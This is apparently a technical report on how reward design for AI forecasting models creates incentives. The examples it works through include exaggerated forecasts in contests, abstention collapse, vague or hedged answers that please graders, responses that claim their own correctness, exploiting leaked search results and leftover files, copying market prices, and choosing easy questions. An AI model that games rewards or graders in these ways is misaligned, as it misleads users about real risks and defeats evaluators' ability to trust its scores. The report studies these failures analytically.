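Foster and Young prove a general version of this result. Suppose a skilled manager's returns are *x*₁ times the benchmark in the first year, *x*₂ times in the second, and so on. A manager with no skill can produce the same record with probability

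1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ).

Someone trying to imitate a record of beating the benchmark by 10% a year therefore has a 62% chance of succeeding over five years and a 39% chance over ten (author's calculations).

Real hedge funds show a related pattern. *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) found that funds that lost value when the risk of a crash was high earned over 6% a year more on average than funds protected against it. This fits the idea that some of the exposed funds' returns are payment for insuring others against disaster. It doesn't show that the managers deceived anyone, since funds can take on such a risk openly and legitimately.

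In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using past returns alone. Delaying bonuses, or taking them back after losses, does not solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager is holding. People who evaluate forecasters have an advantage over these investors because they can read every forecast and notice the zeros, but they may not know whether the right probability was 2% or 0.001%.

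Proper scores also differ from Oz's fees because they penalize a missed disaster. But the penalty has no effect if the developer replaces the model before the disaster happens. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a model that rules it out and is replaced after one year has a 98% chance of leaving with a perfect record, although the disaster has an 18% chance of happening within ten years (author's calculation).

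Leaving early can also favour forecasts that are too high. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on the platform Foretell, who was discussing whether the US government would sue a big technology company within four years. A Yes could come soon and earn many points, but a No would take years to resolve, and the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

### How many rivals make a long shot worthwhile

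The number of contestants helps determine whether it is better to ignore an unlikely event or bet on it. Suppose *N* contestants forecast a single event with probability *p*, care only about coming first, and share the prize if they tie. If all of them answer 0%, each wins 1/*N* of the prize. A contestant who switches to a higher forecast wins the whole prize if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so switching raises their expected winnings when *p* is greater than 1/*N*.

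For a 2% event, a long shot therefore improves a contestant's chance of winning only if there are more than 50 contestants. With 508 entrants, as in the 2022 contest, it helps for any event more likely than about 0.2% (author's calculations). A developer comparing a few checkpoints is more likely to pick one that ignores disasters, while a crowded leaderboard is more likely to be led by an entrant whose long shot happened to come true.

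### Rewarding the best rollout

A trainer could build a contest into the reward by comparing the rollouts on each question. Suppose that among the four ceasefire rollouts from earlier, at 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%, the forecast closest to the outcome gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The 5% rollout wins if nobody signs, and the 45% rollout wins if someone does. If the true probability is 10%, their expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, while the rollout that correctly forecast 10% gets 0 whatever happens.

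On a single yes-or-no question, the best score always goes to the lowest or the highest forecast. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. If the first instead reports more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. Training only on the best-scoring rollout for each question creates the same incentive to exaggerate. For rare events, the rollout with the lowest forecast would win nearly every time.

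Ordinary GRPO also compares rollouts, but this alone does not turn it into a contest. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, explain when it does. For a group of *K* rollouts, they prove that the average update, without the division by the spread of rewards, favours rollouts with a high value of

(the rollout's own expected reward) − (the other rollouts' total expected reward) / (*K* − 1).

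If each rollout's reward is just the Brier score of its own forecast, no rollout affects another's reward. The second term is then the same whatever the rollout forecasts, and training works as intended.

The second term matters when the reward depends on the rest of the group. A trainer might, for example, add a bonus for forecasts that differ from the others, because the model learns nothing when they all agree. A rollout that differs also raises the other rollouts' bonuses, which lowers its own advantage under GRPO. In groups of two, this cancels the bonus. The bonus keeps a third of its intended strength in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight.

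A reward for the share of other rollouts that a rollout beats is different because its total across the group is fixed. It therefore can't improve the group as a whole, but GRPO still trains on it and makes it *K*/(*K* − 1) times as strong.

In one test of their theory, Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. The reward penalized each rollout for matching others in its group. With groups of two, GRPO made the model choose the most common answer almost every time, and its error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With larger groups, the error fell only to 0.18. If 70% of people choose one answer, 20% another and 10% a third, the paper's formula implies that even with groups of eight, the model would end up always giving the most common answer (author's calculation).

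Their method, Team-GRPO, corrected this by rewarding each rollout for how much it changes the group's average reward, which reduced the error to 0.08. The main experiments did not include forecasting, so they do not show that forecasting models trained this way would ignore rare outcomes. But a trainer who asked for scenarios sampled in realistic proportions would be using the same kind of reward and could lose the rare scenarios in the same way.

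### Testing over several periods

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to differ between periods, so that any one election is uncertain in only one of them. The table shows how much this would help if each period had either its own 50/50 election or its own 20 questions about 2% disasters.

| Periods | One committed model beats the honest one | At least one of 20 committed models does | A model that rules out disasters beats the honest one |
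|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Over 99% | 67% |
| 3 | 13% | 93% | 30% |
| 10 | 5% | 68% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 11% | 4% |

(Author's calculations, using the Brier score and assuming that committed models choose sides at random.)

A few periods are enough to catch one reckless model, but a leaderboard with many reckless models needs more. Twenty US presidential elections would take almost 80 years, far longer than any backtest can cover. Elections in different countries would provide more cases, as long as the same global events did not decide them.

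Another suggestion, borrowed from finance, is a risk-adjusted score, which accounts for how much a forecaster's results vary as well as their average. This would expose the model that bets on elections, whose score swings between 0 and 1, but not the model that rules out disasters, because its results are perfectly steady until a disaster happens. Oz's fund would look safe for the same reason.

Such an adjustment would also make the score improper if it were used as a training reward. If a trainer added the variance of the Brier score to its average, the best forecast for an event with a 2% chance would be 5.5% (author's calculation), because scores vary less when forecasts are closer to 50%.

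### Prize lotteries

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They therefore propose a lottery, called ELF, in which better forecasts increase the chance of winning. With *n* forecasters and one question, forecaster *i* wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*R*ᵢ − the average *R* of the others),

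where *R* is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls depending on how they score relative to the others. A forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so the best way to increase the chance of winning is to maximise the expected value of *R*, which means reporting honestly. With several questions, each forecaster's chance is the average over all of them.

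In the election example, suppose an honest forecaster competes with two others who commit to opposite parties. The honest forecaster never wins an ordinary contest. Whichever party wins the election, the lottery gives the honest forecaster a 42% chance of winning, the one who guessed right 54%, and the one who guessed wrong 4%. Before the election, each committed forecaster therefore has only a 29% chance (author's calculations).

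The lottery gives forecasters an incentive to be honest but is bad at finding the best one. With *n* entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster would win a 100-entrant contest at most 2% of the time. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost always picks the most accurate forecaster. But when one election decides 100 questions, the forecaster who guessed right wins most of the lotteries, and the honest one wins the prize only about 10% of the time (author's calculation).

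Neither version works with the logarithmic score, because it has no lower limit. This matters for rare events, because the Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in their probabilities. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has used ELF, partly because organisers don't want to choose winners at random. Sempere and Lawsen add that a lottery for the prize money won't make people honest if they care more about being known as the top forecaster. AI companies that advertise their leaderboard positions may have the same motive.

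A lottery also can't help a developer choose among its own checkpoints. It works by changing how contestants behave, but the checkpoints' forecasts are already fixed, so a lottery would only make the developer more likely to release a worse checkpoint.

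## When hedging and vagueness pay

A contest can reward forecasters for being too bold. Other flaws in a reward encourage them to be too cautious, or to avoid any claim that could prove wrong.

People use the word "hedging" for three different habits. The first is reporting honest uncertainty, as when a forecaster thinks a ceasefire has a 30% chance and says 30%. The second is giving a safer number than the one the forecaster believes, such as 5% for a disaster they think has a 1% chance, to look less foolish if it happens. The third is vague wording, such as "the conflict could enter a new phase", which fits a ceasefire, a stalemate and an escalation equally well.

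A proper score on a precise question doesn't reward shading or vagueness. Vague wording has no effect because the program reads only the final number. Shading a forecast worsens the expected score, though only slightly for rare events under the Brier score. In their scoring-rule comparison, Turtel and colleagues prompted the model to "widen uncertainty" when the evidence was insufficient. If a model responds by raising a correct forecast of 0.1% to 2%, its forecast is twenty times the correct value, but its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0004 (author's calculations).

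### Wrong labels reward caution

When some labels are wrong, a cautious forecast can score better than an accurate one. Suppose a resolver records the wrong outcome for a fraction *η* of questions, whether the true answer is Yes or No. If an event has a true probability *p*, the chance that the resolver records a Yes is

*η* + (1 − 2*η*)*p*.

A proper score rewards the forecaster for predicting what the resolver will record, so this is also the best report.

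| True probability | Best report with 1% errors | With 2% errors | With 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(Author's calculations.)

Error rates in this range are realistic. Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1% to 5% from their earlier work, which used a search-based system to resolve questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an expert forecaster checked 100 of the 1,499 questions that an automated system had resolved and found four wrong outcomes. The paper estimates the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

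A single error rate can mislead, however. For rare events, the rate of false Yes resolutions matters most. If a resolver missed 2% of real events but never recorded a false Yes, the best report for a 0.1% event would be 0.098% (author's calculation). The error rate also depends on the question. A resolver is unlikely to record a nuclear war that didn't happen, but could easily misjudge whether a cyberattack caused "major disruption".

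A trainer who knew the label error rate could correct for it, but the estimate would have to be very precise. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, but the model forecasts 2.1% because 2% of labels are wrong. A trainer who estimates the error rate at 1.9% would correct the forecast to 0.2%, twice the true probability, while one who estimates it at 2.1% would correct the forecast to about zero (author's calculations).

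Paleka and colleagues prove that label noise can also reward clamping, which replaces every forecast below some level *t* with *t*, and every forecast above 1 − *t* with 1 − *t*. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, with those probabilities ranging evenly from 0% to 100%. Honest reports get an average logarithmic score of −(0.5 + *η*). Clamping improves on this, and the best level is

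*t* = 2*η* / (1 + 2*η*).

With 2% errors, *t* is 3.8% and the average score rises from −0.520 to −0.519. The same level is best under the Brier score, but the gain is only 0.00002 (author's calculations). Clamping improves the logarithmic score more because that score heavily penalizes a forecast near 0% when the resolver wrongly records a Yes. The improvement is small, and a clamped forecaster no longer distinguishes between rare events, giving 3.8% to both a 3% risk and a one-in-a-million risk.

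### Words that fit any outcome

Most everyday predictions don't state a probability that can be scored. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed assigning fixed probability ranges to a short list of words.

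The psychologist Philip Tetlock has similarly criticised pundits for claiming that something "could" happen, because such a claim is never wrong and so can't show whether the pundit has any skill. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) describes forecasting tournaments as a remedy, because entrants have to give probabilities that organisers can score.

According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Suppose a forecaster calls a 42% event "possible", then claims to have meant 89% if it happened and 17% if it didn't. Their expected Brier score would be 0.02, compared with 0.24 for honestly saying 42% (author's calculations).

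Probability phrases are even less useful for rare events. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiled averages from studies of people, in which "barely possible" means 13% and "not possible" means 10%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that people also take the same phrase to mean a lower probability for rarer events but, when events are equally common, a higher one for those with severe consequences. Nuclear war is both rare and severe, so the two effects push readers' interpretations in opposite directions.

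Using a language model to convert words like "possible" into probabilities would not fully solve the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models gave such words roughly human-like values, but the models' own beliefs about the statement distorted the result. A grader given the outcome might therefore assign "possible" a higher probability if the event had happened.

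### One answer and a probability

A free-text forecast is much easier to score if the answer is short and comes with a number. Chandak and colleagues used this format to train OpenForecaster, their 8-billion-parameter model. Asked who will become Ukraine's prime minister, it gives one name and a probability *q* that the name is right. A second, smaller model compares the name with the recorded answer, accepting common aliases but otherwise requiring a strict match. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer's true probability is *p*, the expected reward is

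2*pq* − *q*².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct. That maximum is *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability and stating that probability as its confidence.

If a model were rewarded only for its confidence, using an ordinary Brier score, it could get a perfect score by answering "Napoleon" to every question with 0% confidence. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that such a reward encourages worse answers whenever a calibrated model is less than 50% sure.

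Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. The middle columns show what an honest model can expect to earn.

| Reward | Answer with a 60% chance | Answer with a 2% chance | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0 if not | 0.60 | 0.02 | Confidence so inaccurate that always stating 0% would have scored better |
| Brier-style score above | 0.36 | 0.0004 | Better calibration but a smaller gain in accuracy; about 40% of answers were "Unknown" |
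| Sum of the two | 0.96 | 0.0204 | The best accuracy, with an equally good Brier-style score; about 4% of answers were "Unknown" |

(Rewards are the author's calculations.)

The "Unknown" answers are an extreme case of the weak incentive for unsure models described earlier. By a theorem of Che and colleagues, a small increase in the chance of being right raises the expected Brier-style score at a rate of 2*q*, where *q* is the model's confidence. This rate is zero at 0% confidence, and the bonus for correct answers raises it to 1 + 2*q*. The application of the theorem to OpenForecaster is this report's own.

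The bonus does not reward exaggerated confidence, because it doesn't depend on *q*. In one example, the question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and later it answered China with 30%. The right answer was India. Chandak and colleagues describe this as learning to hedge, and it looks like honest hedging, since the articles the model had read didn't settle the question.

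OpenForecaster answered about a third of 302 later questions correctly and had a better Brier-style score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. But asking for a single best guess leaves out unlikely outcomes. If the incumbent has a 90% chance of staying in office and a coup has a 2% chance, the model names the incumbent and doesn't mention the coup. Chandak and colleagues note that a forecaster should ideally report every answer it considers possible, and leave this to future work. Rare risks still need their own yes-or-no questions, and in a separate experiment, training only on free-text questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions.

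### When a broad answer wins

Suppose the question is how relations between two hostile countries will change by March. One rollout answers "they will sign a ceasefire", which has a 10% chance. Another answers "tensions will rise", which has an 80% chance of being true in some sense. If the grader accepts both whenever they are true, the Brier-style score gives the specific answer an expected 0.01 and the broad one 0.64. The broad answer still scores higher as long as the grader accepts it in more than an eighth of the cases where it is true (author's calculations).

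OpenForecaster's training data leave little room for vague answers. About 45% of the answers are names of people and 20% are places, and the resolution criteria specify the form of the answer, such as a full name. The researchers also used a different grader for the final tests, in case the model had learned to exploit the first one. The two graders agreed about 97% of the time. The researchers judged them right in at least 95% of the cases they checked, and the remaining mistakes act like label noise.

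Few studies have directly measured vagueness in language models' forecasts. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) asked for five predictions of research topics in each of 624 cases. In a blind assessment, forecasts from a system called MDF were more general than those from models that had only been prompted, and its descriptions of research approaches were typically four words long. One judge model found a match among the five predictions in 54.5% of cases, and another in only 29.6%, so a trainer using the first judge would have rewarded these forecasts almost twice as often. However, the second judge sometimes failed to return a verdict, which could count as a zero, and the software that reformatted the forecasts may have removed some detail.

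One way to assign a value to specificity is to subtract a reference forecast's score from the model's score on the same statement. If the model's probability is correct, the expected difference under the logarithmic score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence given earlier, which is the expected loss in score from reporting the reference's probability instead.

| Statement | Reference forecast | Model's correct forecast | Expected gain |
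|---|---|---|---|
| Tensions will rise | 78% | 80% | 0.001 |
| The countries will sign a ceasefire by March | 3% | 10% | 0.053 |
| They will sign it in Vienna on 14 February | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

(Author's calculations, invented forecasts.)

When statements are scored against a reference forecast, a broad one such as "tensions will rise" gets almost no reward because everyone already expects it. Adding a lot of detail doesn't help either, because the statement is then so unlikely to come true. The method needs a reference forecast for every statement the model might make, and someone still has to decide whether tensions have risen.

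### Paying a model not to answer

Developers sometimes reward models for admitting that they don't know. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50% for *λ* = 1 and 99% for *λ* = 100.

This works badly for rare events. If a disaster has a 2% chance, answering "No" is right 98% of the time, so the model gains by saying "No" whenever the penalty *λ* is below 49. With a larger penalty, it says "I don't know", the same answer it would give for a coin flip (author's calculation). Either way, the user doesn't learn that the risk is 2%.

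Such rewards can also make a model stop answering altogether, but the evidence is mixed and comes only from factual questions, not forecasts. In *TruthRL* (2025), a reward with a neutral score for declining kept abstention at a useful level, while a simple right-or-wrong reward reduced it almost to zero. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 often led models to decline every question, at which point learning stops.

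Che and colleagues explain how a model can stop answering questions it knows the answers to. If most training questions are too hard for the model, answering loses points on average, so the model learns to decline in general, even when a question is easy. In their experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering, measured across 500 easy questions, fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. They suggest that TruthRL avoided this collapse because its training data may have contained fewer questions on which answering loses points.

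GRPO makes the problem worse by dividing by the spread of rewards. If only one of eight rollouts answers and the rest decline, the answer's advantage is +2.6 if right and −2.6 if wrong, whether the penalty *λ* is 1 or 100. A developer who set *λ* = 100 would then be training the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model always answer and state its confidence, scoring both, and letting the user ignore answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. In their small model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and improved the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not hold for confidence stated in words.

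A trainer who scores probability forecasts has to decide how to score a missing one. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used two schemes, one giving a missing forecast the worst Brier score of 1 and the other giving it 0.25, the same as answering 50%. An honest forecaster can't gain by withholding a forecast under either scheme, because its expected score, *p*(1 − *p*), is never above 0.25. But an overconfident model that answers 90% or 10% on coin flips has an expected score of 0.41, so it would do better under the second scheme by giving no forecast (author's calculation).

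### Reports that sound balanced

People who ask about distant risks often want a report of several pages. Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their training because it is unclear how to grade them. A trainer could ask a language model to rate each report, but the rating might reward cautious prose instead of good forecasts.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of model answers about images, rated by another model. When paired answers were similar in length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions, such as "appears to be". The hedges may not have caused the higher ratings, since careful answers may also be more accurate. But the paper also found that model judges can prefer wordier, more hedged answers even when the content about the image is the same.

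In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to sound like a lawyer. The reward counted citations, legal terms and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. On yes-or-no legal questions, the share of responses with a clear answer fell from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is optimal when a reward depends only on such surface features and doesn't penalize a missing answer. However, the responses also grew until they reached the length limit, which may have cut off answers at the end.

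Graders can also reward a text for what it claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (2026) selected responses that claimed to be correct or to meet the grading criteria. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded them under instructions not to reward such claims alone. A forecasting report could likewise raise its score by claiming to be well calibrated and to have weighed all sides.

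These studies cover images, law and general instructions, so they suggest how forecasting reports might go wrong but don't show how often they do. A sentence such as "a major attack remains unlikely but cannot be ruled out" would probably score well with a grader that rewards balance, even though no outcome could refute it. A trainer could make reports testable by writing precise questions in advance and hiding them from the model that writes the report. A second model that doesn't know the outcomes would then read the report and give a probability for each question. If the reward depended on how well those probabilities scored, a vague report would earn little because it would tell the second model little it didn't already know.

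## Exploiting how a question is resolved

Training teaches a model to predict what the resolver records. Random errors in that record only make the model's best forecast more cautious, but errors that the model can predict or cause are more serious. A model could learn the resolver's habits, look up the answer, favour questions that are easy to score well on or, in the worst case, influence the event itself.

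### Right about the criteria, useless about the event

On January 3, 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Traders on Polymarket had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the US would invade Venezuela in 2026, most of it on a contract that ran until January 31. Quartz reports that Polymarket ruled that the raid was not an invasion. The contract required "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". President Trump had said the US would "run" the country, but Polymarket decided that this statement alone did not make a mission to capture one man an invasion. The price of a Yes share fell below 5%. Some traders accused the company of changing the bet after the fact, and one said it was "plainly absurd" that kidnapping a head of state did not count. A copy of the market, Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela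 by...?*, lists the January and March contracts as resolved at 0%.

The ruling is a defensible reading of a rule about intent to control territory. But a forecaster who gave the January contract 3% the day before the raid would have earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009 without foreseeing the raid at all. Someone deciding whether to move staff out of Caracas would have needed to know the chance of any kind of attack.

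The same raid also decided a contract on whether Maduro would be out by January 31. Fortune (2026) reports that one account made over $400,000 by betting that he would. A model that read both sets of criteria could correctly have given the invasion contract a low probability and the Maduro contract a high one. Reading criteria this closely is a real skill, and it misleads users only when they ask about an invasion in the everyday sense and get an answer about the contract.

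When the criteria leave room for judgement, the best forecast also depends on who applies them. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance of an occupation and a 20% chance of a smaller raid. The best report is 5% if the resolver never counts raids and 25% if the resolver always does. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the resolver will count a raid, the best report is 11%, and 6 of those 11 percentage points come from the possibility that a raid happens and is counted (author's calculations).

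On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, and the outcome stands unless another person challenges it in time. A first challenge usually restarts the process. A further one can send the question to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, which takes two to four days according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Disputes are uncommon overall. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed outcomes, or 1.0%, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) puts the share of disputed markets below 1%. These figures are not error rates, since a challenge can be mistaken and a wrong outcome can go unchallenged.

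However, 1% is large relative to the base rate of a rare event. Disputes probably cluster on questions where something close to the event happened. If 1,000 questions about invasions include five clear invasions and ten disputed raids, the model learns a base rate of 1.5% if the resolver counts the raids as invasions and 0.5% if not (author's calculation).

The rules can also change after a forecast is made. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 questions. Most came after the question was set up but before anyone had proposed an outcome. According to Bloomberg Government's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026), writing rules that fit messy events is a growing problem for prediction markets.

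In the Venezuelan case, people argued and traded over a resolver's interpretation. The reward implies that a language model would learn to predict a particular resolver, but the evidence from Polymarket doesn't test this. There was an opportunity for such learning in September 2025, when a single address submitted 66% of the proposed outcomes in one part of Polymarket's system. A model trained on those questions would mostly be learning from one proposer. Nearly all of those proposals matched the final outcome, which suggests that the proposer's habits rarely mattered.

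One defence is to hide the resolver's identity and use several independent resolvers. This reduces the reward for learning one person's quirks, but resolvers who disagree add noise, and they all still apply the same narrowly worded question. Another defence is to ask separately about related events, such as an air strike, the capture of a leader and the occupation of territory. The trainer then needs more questions, each about a rarer event, and a single crisis may decide all of them.

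### Finding the answer instead of forecasting it

Many forecasting systems search the web, and in a backtest developers often rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested two such filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages dated before the question opened. Another model then rated how much each page revealed about later events.

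| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

Later information leaked into the search results in several ways. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, the search returned a database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text leaked nothing but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of US–Iranian conflict running to 2025 revealed an answer because it listed no war.

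The researchers then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions from 2025, each of which had at least one page that gave the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. The same model had rated the pages, so it may have misread some of them the same way both times, though its ratings matched human annotators' ratings on 76% of a sample.

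The clean pages barely helped. If only leaked pages improve the score, training reinforces the queries that find them. A model might learn to search for frequently updated databases, which would be useless for real forecasts because no page contains the answer yet. El Lahib and colleagues did not train a model, so this is an inference. But models have exploited leaks when trained on other tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes programming tasks in which models recovered the correct code from leftover files or a project's edit history. In one early run, they did so in 12% of all attempts on one set of tasks and in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward.

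Even a faint leak is valuable. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast *h* and the outcome *y*:

(1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*,

where *w* is how far the leak pulls the forecast towards the outcome. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − *w*, so the Brier score shrinks by (1 − *w*)². A model that moves halfway to the answer gets 75% of the benefit of knowing it, and one that moves 30% of the way gets 51%.

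Leaked answers improve a model's score most when the outcome is surprising. Suppose a backtest has 100 questions about events that each have a 1% chance of happening, and one of them happens. If leaks move the model's forecast on every question halfway from 1% to the correct answer, the event that happened accounts for 99% of the improvement in its score (author's calculation). A leaky backtest would therefore make a model look particularly good at foreseeing rare events such as disasters.

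Leaks are also hard to detect from scores. A common check for answers memorised during the original training compares a model's results on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, because models have more information about the period near their cutoff. The researchers prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this legitimate knowledge from leakage. An auditor needs further evidence, such as a sudden drop in performance exactly at a known cutoff, or a comparison with a similar model that could not have seen the answers.

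El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a copy of the web saved before the outcomes were known, although they did not test this. A trainer could then use only questions for which someone had saved the right pages in time. The ranking of search results can also reveal later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Older or simpler search software would avoid this but would find worse evidence. Deleting pages that reveal later events creates another bias, because it removes updated pages whose original versions might have misled the forecaster.

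### Copying the crowd

A model can also find other people's forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that the existing market price or crowd forecast was the most powerful single input on the questions that the benchmark ForecastBench takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, copying the market price would have improved the model's Brier score more than twice as much as training did (author's calculation).

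Copying a crowd's forecast produces accurate forecasts wherever a crowd exists, so it isn't cheating in the way that reading the answer is. But if a model copies human forecasts, the claim that it matches human forecasters is circular. Paleka and colleagues point out that ForecastBench scores unresolved questions against crowd forecasts, so a system that retrieves the current crowd forecast would match them automatically. A model's training text may also contain old forecasts. For example, people had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

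A market price may contain information that a model could not reach by reasoning. The account that profited from Maduro's capture opened less than a week beforehand and bet only on Venezuela. The head of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, told CBS that the bet had the hallmarks of inside information. That was only a suspicion, but a model rewarded for following bets based on inside information would learn little about forecasting a war that nobody is betting on.

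Paleka and colleagues propose giving the model the crowd's forecast openly and measuring how much it improves on it. Copying then earns nothing. The cost is that a strong crowd leaves little room for improvement, so the trainer needs many questions to distinguish skill from luck. The method also works only where a crowd has made a forecast, which excludes many questions about distant or obscure risks. (Using market prices deliberately as the training target is a different method, which a later section covers.)

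### Choosing the questions

If a model could choose which questions to answer, the Brier score would reward it for picking ones whose answers are nearly certain. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.25 on a coin flip but only 0.001 on an event with a 0.1% chance (author's calculation). The model could therefore get an excellent score by answering 0.1% when asked whether a nuclear war will start next Tuesday, without learning to tell when the risk is higher or lower.

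A model that also wrote the resolution criteria could do even better. For example, it could write a question about whether officials will "privately consider" some policy, because a resolver who finds no evidence will record a No. Rewarding the model for questions near 50% wouldn't solve the problem, because it could write questions about coin flips, which research can't help predict. These strategies are all derived from the reward.

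Developers already use language models to write questions, though they don't usually reward the models for making the questions easy. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a pipeline built by the company FutureSearch, which ran it in autumn 2025 to produce questions that would resolve by the end of that year.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Starting texts: 2,000 news articles and 500 company revenue forecasts | 2,500 |
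| Draft questions, up to seven per text, written by a model with web search | 14,073 |
| Questions after another model added precise criteria | 14,073 |
| Questions left after filtering and removing duplicates | 1,499 |

Separate models checked each question. One had to rate its overall quality "great", another had to rate its lack of ambiguity "great", and a third had to be very certain that software could resolve it. A fourth made a quick forecast to identify trivial questions. The researchers had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. If applied to a training set about rare events, that filter would remove the relevant questions.

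Professional forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and judged 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. In a separate sample of 100 questions, three had no valid answer, for an estimated rate of 3.9%, compared with the roughly 8% of questions that Metaculus has historically cancelled. The four resolution errors mentioned earlier came from this second sample. Two were wrong answers, one wrongly resolved yes and one wrongly resolved no, and the other two were questions that the resolver should have cancelled.

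Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 handled the 131 on which they disagreed. The Gemini copies tended to accept search snippets at face value and would not have cancelled any questions. They also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. When asked whether the US would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, they got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. A correct answer required searching the list itself.

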